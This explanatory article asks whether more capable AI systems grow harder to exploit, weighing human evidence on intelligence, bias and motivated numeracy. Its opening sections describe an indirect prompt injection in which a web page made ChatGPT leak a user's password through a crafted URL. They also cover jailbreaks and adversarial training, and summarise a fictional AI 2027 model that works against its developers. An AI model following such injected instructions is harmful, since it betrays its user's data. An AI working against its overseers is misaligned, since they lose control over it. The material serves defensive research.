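# What human evidence implies about whether more capable AI becomes harder to exploit

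## What does it mean for a more capable system to be harder to exploit?

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems become harder to trick as they become more capable. *Robustness* is how well a system keeps behaving correctly when an adversary chooses its inputs. Researchers have studied it for more than a decade in image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models. It matters more now that companies let language models read email, browse the web and run code for users, because anyone who tricks the model gains some use of that access. One argument is that clever people fall for scams, cults and bad arguments, so clever machines will probably stay exploitable too unless someone specifically defends them.

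Few people are better prepared to spot a scam email than Troy Hunt, a security researcher who runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their data has leaked. In March 2025 he received an email warning of a restriction on his newsletter account, followed its link to a counterfeit login page, and typed in his password and one-time code. He overlooked that his password manager had not filled in his login, as it normally does on the real site, according to his account quoted in Petri's *Cybersecurity Expert Troy Hunt Falls Victim to Phishing Attack*. The attackers got about 16,000 subscribers' email addresses, according to Have I Been Pwned's *Troy Hunt's Mailchimp List Data Breach*. Hunt had caught a great many similar emails before. In his explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), he called tiredness a major factor.

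*Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (Gleave, 2024) describes a comparable failure in an AI model, which the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated on ChatGPT. The user pastes in a web address and ChatGPT fetches the page, which is an ordinary request. The page contains instructions that ChatGPT then follows. It requests a second address with a password from the user's earlier chats written into it, which sends the password to whoever runs the second site.

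### Terms

*General capability* is how well a person or model performs across many unrelated tasks, as measured by intelligence tests or broad benchmarks. To *exploit* a target is to make it act against its own aims, or those of the people it serves, by choosing what it sees or is told. Stealing a model's files from a server doesn't count. A *targeted defence* is training, knowledge or a rule aimed at a particular kind of manipulation, such as a course on phishing or a habit of only entering passwords that the password manager offers. A person can have high general capability and little targeted defence, or the reverse.

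Two kinds of exploit are common with language models. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions meant to override the model's legitimate ones, and it is *indirect* when the attacker hides it in material the model reads, as Rehberger did. Usage varies, and Gleave calls Rehberger's attack a jailbreak. The distinction is useful because the person who jailbreaks a model is usually its user, whereas an indirect injection turns the model against its user.

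The best-known targeted defence for models is *adversarial training*, training a model on attacks against it to make it resist them. Gleave's team used about the simplest version. They attacked the model, added the attacks to a dataset, trained the model further on a mixture of those attacks and ordinary examples, and repeated the cycle. They included ordinary examples because a model trained only on attacks loses its ability to do its original task.

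Researchers usually report robustness as an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks, or of attacked examples, on which the target fails. The rate is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other language models over 50 harmful requests, and counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 tries worked. Gleave's team tested models that sort text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, and counted the cases a model got right before the attack and wrong after it. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable. If each try had an independent 5% chance of working, for example, allowing 25 tries would produce a success rate of about 72%.

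"Harder to exploit" can mean that the same attack works less often, or that an attacker needs more resources to succeed as often. It can also describe resistance to typical attempts or to the best attempt anyone can find. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks in 2026. Despite that good record, sham job interviewers persuaded one of its engineers to download a malicious "assignment" onto his work computer, which was the main way in for a theft of about $6.4 billion.

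After the theft, a security specialist at Fortra asked about controls on what staff can download and run on a company laptop. Such controls work however gullible the employee is. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 453*, applies the same idea to AI agents by comparing them to toddlers, whose safety depends partly on their own common sense and partly on how adults have arranged their surroundings. Safe surroundings can keep an exploitable model from doing much damage, but they don't make it less exploitable.

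### Four claims that people run together

Arguments about capability and robustness tend to slide between four claims:

- Capability alone brings robustness. A model that understands more will see through more, with no special training against attacks.
- Capability leaves robustness unchanged. The smarter model makes fewer ordinary mistakes and falls to attacks just as often.
- Capability adds new weaknesses. Some attacks work only on a system clever enough to follow them.
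- Capability makes targeted defences work better. The same lesson about attacks does more for a smarter pupil.

The claim about targeted defences is compatible with any of the others because it concerns a different quantity. Let A(c, d) be the attack success rate against a system with capability c and an amount d of targeted defence, with the attacker held fixed. Capability alone helps if A(c, 0) falls as c rises, hurts if it rises, and does nothing if it stays the same. Capability makes defences work better if A(c, 0) − A(c, d), the reduction in attack success due to the defence, grows with c. In the invented figures below, this difference grows in each case.

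| Effect of capability alone | Weaker model: undefended, then defended | Stronger model: undefended, then defended | Points removed: weaker, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings robustness | 80%, 60% | 50%, 10% | 20, 40 |
| Changes nothing | 80%, 60% | 80%, 40% | 20, 40 |
| Adds weaknesses | 80%, 60% | 95%, 65% | 20, 30 |

In the bottom row, the defence helps the stronger model more, but that model still fails more often than the weaker one when both have it. A larger benefit from defence therefore doesn't guarantee a safer product. In the top row, if capability alone had already reduced the attack success rate to 5%, no defence could remove more than 5 percentage points, and the comparison would have to use proportions instead.

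Vulnerability to different attacks can also change in different ways. Gleave guessed that jailbreaks that socially engineer a model, such as by talking it into a persona, might become a bigger problem as models become more capable. He expected that enough adversarial training would eliminate attacks that append meaningless strings to a request. If he is right, a model can be more robust than its predecessor and still have weaknesses its predecessor lacked.

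In practice, almost all released models have had some safety training, in amounts that companies mostly don't disclose, so comparing these models mixes the effects of capability and defence. In tests by Panfilov and colleagues, more capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak, but four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their benchmark scores predicted, which the researchers attributed to heavy safety tuning. They would have preferred to measure defensive effort directly, for example by the computing power each company used for safety training, but no such figures are public, so they used general benchmark scores as a stand-in.

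### The argument from human evidence

Stated in full, the argument from people to AI runs as follows:

1. General ability does not protect people from manipulation unless they also have targeted defences.
2. Ability sometimes helps people rationalize, which means building reasons for a conclusion or action they already favoured on other grounds.
3. AI systems resemble people in the relevant respects.
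4. So capability alone will not make AI systems hard to exploit, and it may open new attacks on them.

The conclusion has two parts, which rest on different premises. The first, that capability alone won't be enough to prevent exploitation, follows from the claim about protection and the resemblance between people and AI. The second, that capability may open new attacks, draws on the claim about rationalization. If the research on rationalization turned out to be wrong, the first part could still hold.

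"Does not protect" in premise 1 is ambiguous. On a weak reading, it means that ability does not make people immune. Hunt's case establishes that, but it supports only the conclusion that capable AI systems will sometimes fail, which hardly anyone denies. On a strong reading, ability makes no difference to how often people are fooled, and the parallel for AI is that capability leaves robustness unchanged. Anecdotes cannot establish the strong reading, because they leave out the less able people who faced the same trick. That requires studies that measure ability with a test, expose everyone to the same manipulation and count who falls for it, preferably with a separate measure of what participants already knew about that kind of trick. Hunt's case is also poor support for the "unless" clause, because he had targeted defences, including a tool that gave him a warning sign, and he was tired.

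Testing premise 2 requires a different kind of experiment, in which participants weigh the same evidence when it favours their side and when it goes against them. If the premise is true, the gap between the two conditions should be larger among more able participants. Even a solid result would not by itself show that they are easier to exploit, because a habit of rationalizing can be exploited only if someone else can steer it, by planting the conclusion that the clever person will then defend.

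Human studies cannot test premise 3. Evidence for it has to come from comparing how people and models fail and whether those failures have the same causes. It is probably the weakest premise, since language models and people acquire their abilities in very different ways. We can avoid relying on it by attacking models of different capability, with and without targeted defences, and counting how many attacks succeed. Where good measurements of this kind exist, they should outweigh any analogy. The human evidence is then most useful as a starting expectation for systems nobody has built yet and attacks nobody has tried.

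Even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't count against the claim that targeted defences work better on more capable systems. Someone could accept the argument and still expect highly capable AI to be very hard to exploit, provided its developers build those defences.

### Two opposed expectations

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023), an influential essay from an AI safety research nonprofit, argued against a common assumption among safety researchers that systems would become robust on their own as they grew more capable and general. It noted that researchers had described in 2013 how tiny, deliberately chosen changes fool image classifiers, and that the best classifiers were still vulnerable to them nearly ten years later. Language models remained exploitable after substantial adversarial training, and FAR.AI's own researchers had built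 an opponent that beat a superhuman Go program. Making systems more robust also reduced their ordinary performance. A leading robust classifier of 2022 labelled 84% of unaltered images correctly, a level that ordinary classifiers had reached four years earlier.

FAR.AI conceded that "capabilities often do improve robustness", and that much of the vulnerability at the time came from incompetence, which better systems might outgrow. But it worried that robustness might improve more slowly than capability as systems scale up. The gap between what a system can do and what it can withstand would then widen, even if each new model were slightly more robust than the last.

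In its essay, FAR.AI suggested that humans may also have adversarial examples, inputs crafted to make them fail, and that these are just harder to find because experiments on people are expensive and researchers can't inspect a brain the way they inspect a network. It also cited cult members who gave up their possessions, their liberty and sometimes their lives, even though humans evolved among other humans who were trying to manipulate them. The cult example shows that human-level intelligence is not sufficient for robustness, but not whether more intelligent people join cults less often, so it supports only the weak reading of premise 1.

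In the essay, FAR.AI gave a subjective probability of 20% that someone would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution), 45% that the solution would come afterwards, and 35% that it would never come. The last two add up to an 80% chance that the first transformative systems would be exploitable. The bar for "solved" was low, requiring only that nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. A system that attackers could permanently trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still have passed. These probabilities were guesses from early 2023 with no model behind them, and are now useful mainly as a record of how pessimistic a well-informed group was at the time.

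The well-known forecast *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) reflects the opposite expectation. It is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose systems become superhuman. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a model that could help amateurs build a biological weapon, but the danger stays contained because the model is "extremely robust to jailbreaks" as long as it runs on the company's own servers. By August, the company is assuring the US president that it has dealt with the jailbreaks typical of earlier models. In the darker of the two endings, a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) shows in 2028 that a far more capable successor would always refuse malicious requests, and a note adds that this particular safety case is true.

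That robustness covers only jailbreaks by outsiders. In the July entry, an evaluator still gets dangerous help from the model by training it further on biological weapons data, and the successor that turns away every bad actor is itself working against the people who built it. Kokotajlo and colleagues also don't say that capability alone produced the resistance. Their fictional company trains its models at length to follow a written specification and keeps patching their weak spots. This fits the idea that targeted defences work better on capable systems at least as well as it fits the idea that capability brings robustness by itself.

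Panfilov and colleagues cite the scenario as a prediction that AI will become impossible to jailbreak, and object that it comes with no empirical evidence. They do see two trends in that direction, at least for the kind of attack a human would make through conversation, without access to the model's internals. Safety mechanisms are getting stronger, and models are getting smarter. Because both are happening at once, it is hard to tell how much of any improvement is due to capability.

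## Are more intelligent people harder to mislead?

Much of the research on the first premise, that general ability alone doesn't protect people from manipulation, comes from Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, and from people responding to him. He has compared people's intelligence with how well they resist tempting errors. The experiments test whether a misleading question, or a participant's own opinion, leads to a bad judgement. Con artists use both, so the results are relevant, but they are indirect evidence about manipulation because in most of the experiments nobody is trying to cheat the participants.

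### Intelligence and rational thinking

Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, argue that intelligence tests leave out a large part of good thinking. They call this part rational thinking, which means choosing actions that suit one's goals and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. An intelligence test might ask someone to complete a pattern or continue a series of numbers. Such questions rarely have a wrong answer that springs to mind, whereas psychologists build tests of rational thinking around such answers. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, Stanovich explains that he coined "dysrationalia" to describe irrational thinking in people of adequate intelligence.

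The distinction rests on a theory of two kinds of thinking. According to Evans and Stanovich (2013), fast, automatic processes supply a default answer, which stands unless slower reasoning intervenes. Slower reasoning lets people think through hypothetical situations and depends heavily on working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. Intelligence tests measure how well people reason when they try. They are worse at predicting whether people will try unprompted, which depends partly on *thinking dispositions*, habits such as looking for evidence against one's own view.

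*Acquired Knowledge and Bias Susceptibility* (Burič, 2023) lists three ways to fall for a bias: lacking the relevant knowledge, failing to notice that an intuition conflicts with it, and failing to suppress the intuition. Getting the right answer by deliberate reasoning means avoiding all three, so on this account ability helps only under certain conditions.

A problem from Stanovich and West shows how this works. A virus infects 1 in 1,000 people. A test comes back positive for everyone who has the virus and for 5% of people who don't. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%, but the right answer is about 2%. Among 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 of the other 999 also test positive, so only one of about 51 positive results is a true case.

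To work this out, a person has to know that the rarity of a disease affects what a positive result means. Someone who has never learned this has no basis for rejecting 95%, however clever they are. Someone who has learned it still has to notice that it applies here, which is easy to miss because subtracting 5 from 100 feels like a complete answer. Then they have to set 95% aside and keep several quantities in mind while they count the false alarms. Intelligence helps most with the last of these tasks and probably helps people acquire the knowledge, but it does little for someone who sees no reason to doubt their first answer.

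Troy Hunt seems to have fallen for a phishing page because he didn't notice it was one, since he knew about phishing and could easily have closed the page.

The evidence supports the individual conditions better than Stanovich's theory of how they interact. In 2018 he proposed that people who have practised a rule until it is automatic should very easily notice when an intuition breaks it. Burič tested this on 196 adults. On logic problems, they averaged 0.86 correct answers out of 4 when the believable answer was wrong, against 3.54 when it was correct. People who knew the rules better were modestly more accurate, with a correlation between knowledge and accuracy of .20 for logic problems and .34 for problems about base rates (how common something is to begin with), where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But people who could apply the rules under time pressure while memorizing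 a pattern of dots were mostly no better at noticing when an intuition broke a rule, judging by their response times and confidence.

More able people may even do worse when they lack the relevant knowledge. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, gave 331 adults aged 18 to 35 problems much like the one about the virus. Participants who did better on a pattern-completion test gave answers further from the truth, with a correlation of .32 between score and error. Stanovich and West had found the same in 1998, perhaps because less able participants were guessing in both studies. In one problem the tempting answer is 99.5% and the right one is about 67%. Someone who understands the question well enough to pick the tempting figure is off by over 30 points, while someone who doesn't understand it and guesses 50% is off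 by about 17.

### Opinions that ability does not correct

The strongest evidence that intelligence does not make people harder to mislead concerns *myside bias*, the tendency to evaluate or produce evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinion. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed studies of this bias and found that its size has very little relation to intelligence.

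In one set of studies in the review, the psychologist Paul Klaczynski and colleagues gave people descriptions of flawed experiments, some supporting the reader's opinions and some contradicting them. People with higher verbal ability criticized both kinds better. But people tended to be harsher on the experiments that contradicted their opinions, and the size of this bias was unrelated to verbal ability.

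Stanovich and West used a different design, in which each participant saw only one version of a question. They told one group of Americans that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and asked whether the United States should ban it. In that group, 78.4% said yes. They told another group the same about the Ford Explorer, to which the statistic really applied, and asked whether Germany should ban it. In this group, 51.4% said yes. The 27-point difference was no smaller among participants with above-median intelligence than among those below the median. Part of the difference may come from reluctance to tell a foreign government what to ban, rather than from favouring one's own side, but that wouldn't explain why ability made no difference.

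They also looked at 15 policy questions on which people's circumstances influenced their beliefs. Smokers, for example, played down the harm of second-hand smoke. The bias was no smaller in the more able half of the sample on any of the 15 questions. In other studies that the review covers, participants wrote arguments for and against a proposal, such as raising tuition fees. They wrote more arguments for their own side, and the size of the difference was unrelated to ability.

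Most of the participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, which makes any correlation with ability look weaker. If students' scores spread only 70% as widely, a true correlation of .20 would appear as about .14. The narrower range can hide a small effect but probably not a large one, and the review reports that several of the correlations were zero. But it gives few sample sizes, so it is hard to tell how small an effect the studies could have detected.

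Stanovich, West and Toplak suggest that instructions explain why intelligence helps people judge whether a logical argument with an unbelievable conclusion is valid, but doesn't help here. In the logic tasks, experimenters tell participants to assume that the premises are true even if they seem false, whereas people evaluating an essay on abortion get no such instruction. More intelligent people are better at setting their beliefs aside when told to, but seem no more likely to realize unprompted that they should.

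The bias in these results is roughly constant in size. The motivated numeracy hypothesis, that people who are good with numbers become *more* polarized on political data, is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

### The bias blind spot

People also tend to think that they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. In a 2012 study by Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich, participants read descriptions of biases and rated how prone they and the average person were to each one. The blind spot was no smaller, and if anything slightly larger, among people with higher scores on college admissions tests and among those with more reflective and open-minded habits of thought. A New Yorker article presented this as evidence that clever people are more susceptible to biases. A commenter in the online discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*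 objected that the paper's title claimed only that cognitive sophistication "does not attenuate" the blind spot.

The participants had reported their own admissions scores, which people may misremember or inflate. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) tested ability directly in two experiments, with 653 and 404 adults from Canada and the United States. The correlation between ability and the size of the blind spot was .20 in both. This is a small effect, with ability accounting for about 4% of the variation. But Mandel and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Scopelliti and colleagues that found no relationship with verbal admissions scores and a small negative one with mathematics scores.

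Having a larger blind spot is different from being easier to deceive. The blind spot is the gap between how biased people think they are and how biased they think others are. That gap can be accurate, because some people really are less biased than average. In the first experiment, more able people rated themselves as less biased. In the second, their self-ratings matched everyone else's, but they rated other people as more biased. The second experiment also measured actual biases. The size of the blind spot didn't predict how biased people were on five of the six tasks, and on the sixth, people with a larger blind spot were less biased.

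Some of the blind spot may come from the way researchers ask about it. They tell participants that people in general show a certain bias, then ask how much the average respondent shows it. Participants who believe the experimenter will give a high rating, but they can believe the experimenter without rating themselves high. Mandel and colleagues found more support for this explanation than for the two alternatives they tested.

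A blind spot could still make people easier to manipulate if it led them to skip precautions, such as a training course they thought they didn't need. That is plausible for intelligent people who are used to being right, but neither experiment tested it.

### Biases that shrink with ability

That second experiment gives some of the clearest evidence against the premise. Each participant saw one of two versions of each task, and Mandel and colleagues checked whether responses differed less between versions among more able people.

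| Bias | What happens | Smaller in more able people? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | An irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it | Yes |
| Outcome bias | People judge a decision by how it happened to turn out | Yes |
| Belief bias | People accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable | Yes |
| Conjunction fallacy | A detailed story seems more likely than a simpler one it includes | No |
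| Halo effect | One good quality improves judgements of unrelated ones | No |
| Self-serving bias | People take credit for success and excuse failure | No |

Earlier research suggested that anchoring and outcome bias did not belong in the first group. In 2008, Stanovich and West reported that many biases, including anchoring, outcome bias, framing effects, the sunk-cost effect and myside bias, were uncorrelated with ability across seven studies (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Keith Stanovich and what IQ is good for*, 2009). In a further experiment, they found that more able people were better at avoiding some other errors, including belief bias and denominator neglect, which is attending to the number of winning tickets and ignoring the total. The 2022 result for anchoring was statistically weak (p = .03) and could be a fluke, but the result for outcome bias was stronger (p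 = .001).

Disagreements like this are unsurprising, because a single reasoning problem is a noisy measure. A lapse of attention or a lucky guess changes the score, and this noise weakens correlations. Stanovich and West put the usual correlation between intelligence and tests of probabilistic or scientific reasoning at .20 to .35. Tests with more questions average out some of the noise and produce higher correlations. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a correlation of .61 between an inventory of decision-making skills and a pattern-completion test. They also cite one of .695 between Stanovich's own 20-part test of rational thinking and a short test of verbal ability, which is hard to reconcile with reading his work as evidence that intelligence and rationality are nearly unrelated.

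Burgoyne and colleagues dealt with the noise statistically, by estimating the common factor behind several tests. In one type of problem, they told participants that a group contained 4 men and 996 women, described a randomly chosen member in stereotypically male terms, and asked whether the person was more likely a man or a woman. Scores on these problems correlated only .33 with pattern completion. But the problems had a reliability of .46, where 1 would mean no noise, and pattern completion had a reliability of .81. The standard correction for noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which gives .33 / √(.46 × .81) ≈ .54. Their full model, with ten ability tests and three rationality tests, also gave a correlation of .54 between general intelligence and rationality.

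That is a strong relationship, but it allows many exceptions. If both traits follow a bell curve and correlate at .54, about 26% of people at the 84th percentile of intelligence would be below average in rational thinking, compared with 50% if the traits were unrelated. The estimate is limited because it rests mostly on problems about probability and the tests didn't cover myside bias. The researchers had also dropped the diagnostic problems on which more able people did worse, because including them would have made the rationality factor hard to interpret.

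Some researchers think even this separates intelligence and rationality too much. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh analysed data from 1,570 twins. Bates measured rationality with the cognitive reflection test, a short test of whether people override an intuitive but wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Bates found that adding a separate factor for rationality explained the results no better than general intelligence alone, and he called the test "a great little IQ test".

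Toplak, West and Stanovich (2011), in *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, had found that the same test predicted who would avoid other biases even after they controlled for intelligence. They suggested that it captures people's tendency to settle for the first answer that comes to mind. Both findings may be right, because a test can draw mainly on intelligence and still measure something else that shows only when researchers compare it with other reasoning tasks, which Bates's study didn't include. His result is good evidence that intelligence helps people catch errors on short mathematical puzzles, but little evidence about political opinions or framing effects.

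Ability can also help people who don't have a wrong intuition to override. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Thompson and colleagues in which more intelligent people were more likely to get reasoning problems right on their first, intuitive response. After enough practice, the right answer may be the first to come to mind, in which case a person wouldn't need a warning.

### Conspiracy theories and other false beliefs

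False beliefs that spread through a population are closer to what a manipulator might plant than puzzle errors are, since puzzles have agreed answers and nobody profits from a mistake. Bensley (2023), in *Critical Thinking, Intelligence, and Unsubstantiated Beliefs*, reviewed research on such beliefs and concluded that critical thinking explains people's rejection of false conspiracy theories more fully than intelligence does. This fits Stanovich's view that general ability is not all that matters. Intelligence may still make a difference, even if it is the weaker predictor.

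Stanovich also argues that some acquired ideas, which he calls "contaminated mindware", are harmful and resist criticism. They are often fairly complicated, so they may appeal to clever people as much as to anyone else. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, a forum summary of his work, cites a survey of a Canadian branch of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, in which 44% believed in astrology and 56% in extraterrestrial visitors. But people who join Mensa are an unusual subset of intelligent people, and without a comparison group the survey doesn't show whether members were more or less credulous than the public. Like the example of cult members, it supports only the weak reading of the premise.

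However, the idea of contaminated mindware adds to the three conditions that a manipulator can supply false knowledge as well as exploit missing knowledge. For example, they can give the target a false rule for telling trustworthy sources from corrupt ones. If the target applies the rule carefully, being good at noticing conflicts and overriding intuitions would help them reach the wrong conclusion.

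### Protection that depends on the manipulation

On average, intelligence partly protects people from being misled, but the evidence suggests that the amount of protection depends on the kind of manipulation. Correlations of .5 to .7 between intelligence and broad tests of rational thinking are too large for ability to make no general difference to how often people are fooled. The benefit ranges from roughly none for myside bias to substantial on probability problems. Ability helps most when people know the relevant rule and something prompts them to use it.

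These results still suggest that clever people are vulnerable to a competent manipulator. Experimenters can help participants by warning them to set their beliefs aside, but a scammer won't. A scammer also shows the target only one version of an offer, as in the experiment on the two cars, and can choose a version that suits the target's opinions. Ability has helped least in the laboratory under these conditions. However, the conclusion about manipulation is an inference from tests of bias, and measuring the effect would require experiments with real attempts at deception.

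A warning to ignore one's beliefs is a simple targeted defence, and more able people seem to benefit more from it. If so, the human evidence supports the claim that capability makes targeted defences work better at least as much as it supports pessimism about capable systems. However, the tasks with warnings were mostly logic problems, while those without were mostly about politics and social issues, so the type of task may explain some of the difference. A better experiment would give everyone the same task, warn a random half of them, and check whether the warning helped the more able participants most.

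## Does reasoning skill help people defend false conclusions?

The argument from people to AI also relies on the premise that ability sometimes helps people rationalize. Only a bias that grows with ability would support this premise, and the studies of myside bias didn't find one. The best-known evidence of such a bias comes from an experiment in which Americans read a small table of numbers about gun control. The experiment led to the motivated numeracy hypothesis.

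### The skin-cream and gun-control problems

*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) compared two explanations of why the public stays divided over factual questions such as whether a gun law reduces crime. One is that people don't understand the evidence well enough, so those who are better with numbers should disagree less. The other is that people protect their standing in their group. One voter's opinion about gun control has practically no effect on crime, but a voter who disagrees with their group can lose friends. On this explanation, numerate people should be more divided, because they have the same incentive to agree with their group and more skill at making the evidence fit its view.

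The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of *numeracy*, the ability and disposition to use quantitative information, and asked about their party and ideology. Each participant then saw one of four versions of a problem. Two versions described a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. The other two compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that hadn't, and participants had to say whether cities with a ban were more likely to see crime fall or rise. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reproduces the numbers for one of the gun-control versions. The last column below was not part of the problem.

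| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 223/298 = 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 107/128 = 83.6% |

Most people take one of two shortcuts. They compare 223 with 75, which ignores the cities without a ban, or they compare 223 with 107, which ignores that more than twice as many cities had a ban as did not. Both shortcuts suggest that the ban made crime worse, but the proportions show that crime rose less often where there was a ban. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would fail. In the other gun-control version they swapped the column headings, so the shortcuts made the ban look effective while the correct comparison counted against it.

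A liberal Democrat looking at the table above will find the quick answer unwelcome, and so has a reason to look again. A numerate Democrat who does will probably find the mistake, while a less numerate one may not. With the headings swapped, the quick answer is welcome, so a Democrat at any level of skill may stop there and be wrong. The reverse is true for a conservative Republican. Numeracy should therefore help when the right answer is *congenial*, meaning that it fits the person's politics, and help little or not at all when it isn't. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of numeracy depends on whether the right answer is congenial.

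Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream versions, numeracy helped and politics made no meaningful difference. But only people in roughly the top tenth on numeracy reached 75% accuracy. For the gun-control versions, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who answered seven numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three correctly. The table gives the estimated gain in accuracy from the higher score, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

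| Right answer on gun control | Liberal Democrats | Conservative Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 32 ± 20 | 21 ± 16 |
| Uncongenial | 11 ± 20 | 3 ± 16 |

Less numerate partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't. Among more numerate partisans, the gap was 45 points. The difference between the two gaps, 20 ± 16 points, is the motivated numeracy effect.

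### Three claims about the gap

People cite this experiment for three different claims. Let G be the gap in accuracy between congenial and uncongenial problems.

- Motivated reasoning exists: G is above zero. (*Motivated reasoning* is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants rather than by accuracy.)
- Skill does not remove it: G stays above zero among highly skilled people.
- Skill amplifies it: G is larger among highly skilled people than among others.

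Only amplification would support the idea that ability helps people rationalize. It also doesn't follow that skilled people believe more falsehoods, since all four estimated gains in the table are positive. Numerate partisans were further apart because they were right more often when the right answer suited their politics, and they were at least as accurate as other people when it didn't. A manipulator spreading a falsehood that suited participants' politics would have done about as well against numerate participants as against the rest, but no better.

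The experiment is also a poor example of rationalization, in the sense of building reasons for a favoured conclusion, because participants didn't have to argue for anything. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) argues that the mechanism Kahan proposes involves a motivation to reason but no motivated reasoning. A numerate Democrat who distrusts the quick answer, checks it and finds the right one has reasoned well. The bias is in when people check. This is different from being skilled at defending false conclusions, though an attacker could still exploit it by making a false conclusion pleasant enough that the target doesn't check it.

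### Attempts to repeat the result

The interval around the 20-point estimate is wide, from 4 to 36, so other researchers needed to repeat the experiment. An early attempt led to an argument over what counts as a replication. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, gave 76 Brown University students several problems each and reported that they had failed to replicate the effect. Participants did better on congenial problems, but numeracy made no difference to the size of the gap. That comparison included only 55 of the students, and almost none of the 76 were conservative.

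Kahan objected by email that such a study couldn't test his result, and asked for a correction. *Failure of failure to replicate* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces the exchange. Ballarini agreed that they should have used another word. Sloman conceded that they could have called it a "conceptual" replication but stood by the report. Gelman sided with Kahan, as did the psychologist Brandt in *Key Insight* (2017). Brandt pointed out that giving each student more problems helps to compare problems but does little to compare people of different numeracy or politics. His conclusion that the study provides little evidence about motivated numeracy either way seems right.

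*Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the gun control data with data on whether a stricter immigration policy reduced or increased radicalization. The 746 participants, mostly British, were more likely to misread data that conflicted with their political values. This bias was no larger or smaller among more numerate people, on either of two measures of political outlook (p = 0.72 and p = 0.87). The researchers ran out of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants, so they could have missed a modest effect. Everyone also had to spend ten minutes researching the topic or a related one online before seeing the table, which may have changed how they approached it.

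Connor and colleagues say in their abstract that they "reproduce the motivated numeracy effect" but found no evidence of extra polarization among highly numerate people, so they use the name to mean only the political bias. They list four earlier successful replications, including one by Kahan and Ellen Peters themselves with 1,596 participants and an Australian study of climate change with 504.

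Three years later, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. The failures include Connor's study; an experiment on problem difficulty, *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020); and a study of 1,500 people, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022). Of the four successes on Connor's list, this count includes only the Australian study. Because the tally depends on who is counting, the size and design of the individual studies matter more than the totals.

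One of the largest replications, a 2021 study by Emil Persson and colleagues, did not find the effect consistently. It had 3,000 participants, nearly three times as many as the original, and the team preregistered it, committing publicly to their methods and analysis in advance. According to Yu and Opfer, the team found no general interaction between ideology and numeracy. Stagnaro and colleagues class the result as mixed. *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) describes the study as an unsuccessful replication, and three of the four people who wrote that paper had also worked on the replication.

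### The strongest test

Kahan and Peters had argued that replications might have failed because their samples were small and unrepresentative of Americans. To answer this, Stagnaro and colleagues preregistered a study that used the numbers from the original table. They recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that uses random sampling to represent the US population, and one of the original authors confirmed beforehand that the panel was suitable.

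Each participant got one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. They stated their position, took a nine-question numeracy test, and read about a study comparing cities that had adopted a policy with cities that hadn't. Then they said what the study's table of results showed. As before, randomly assigned labels determined which conclusion was right.

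People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer was congenial (confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were more accurate both when the answer was congenial (coefficient 0.111) and when it was uncongenial (0.110). Numeracy therefore made essentially no difference to the gap (estimated interaction 0.002, P = 0.94).

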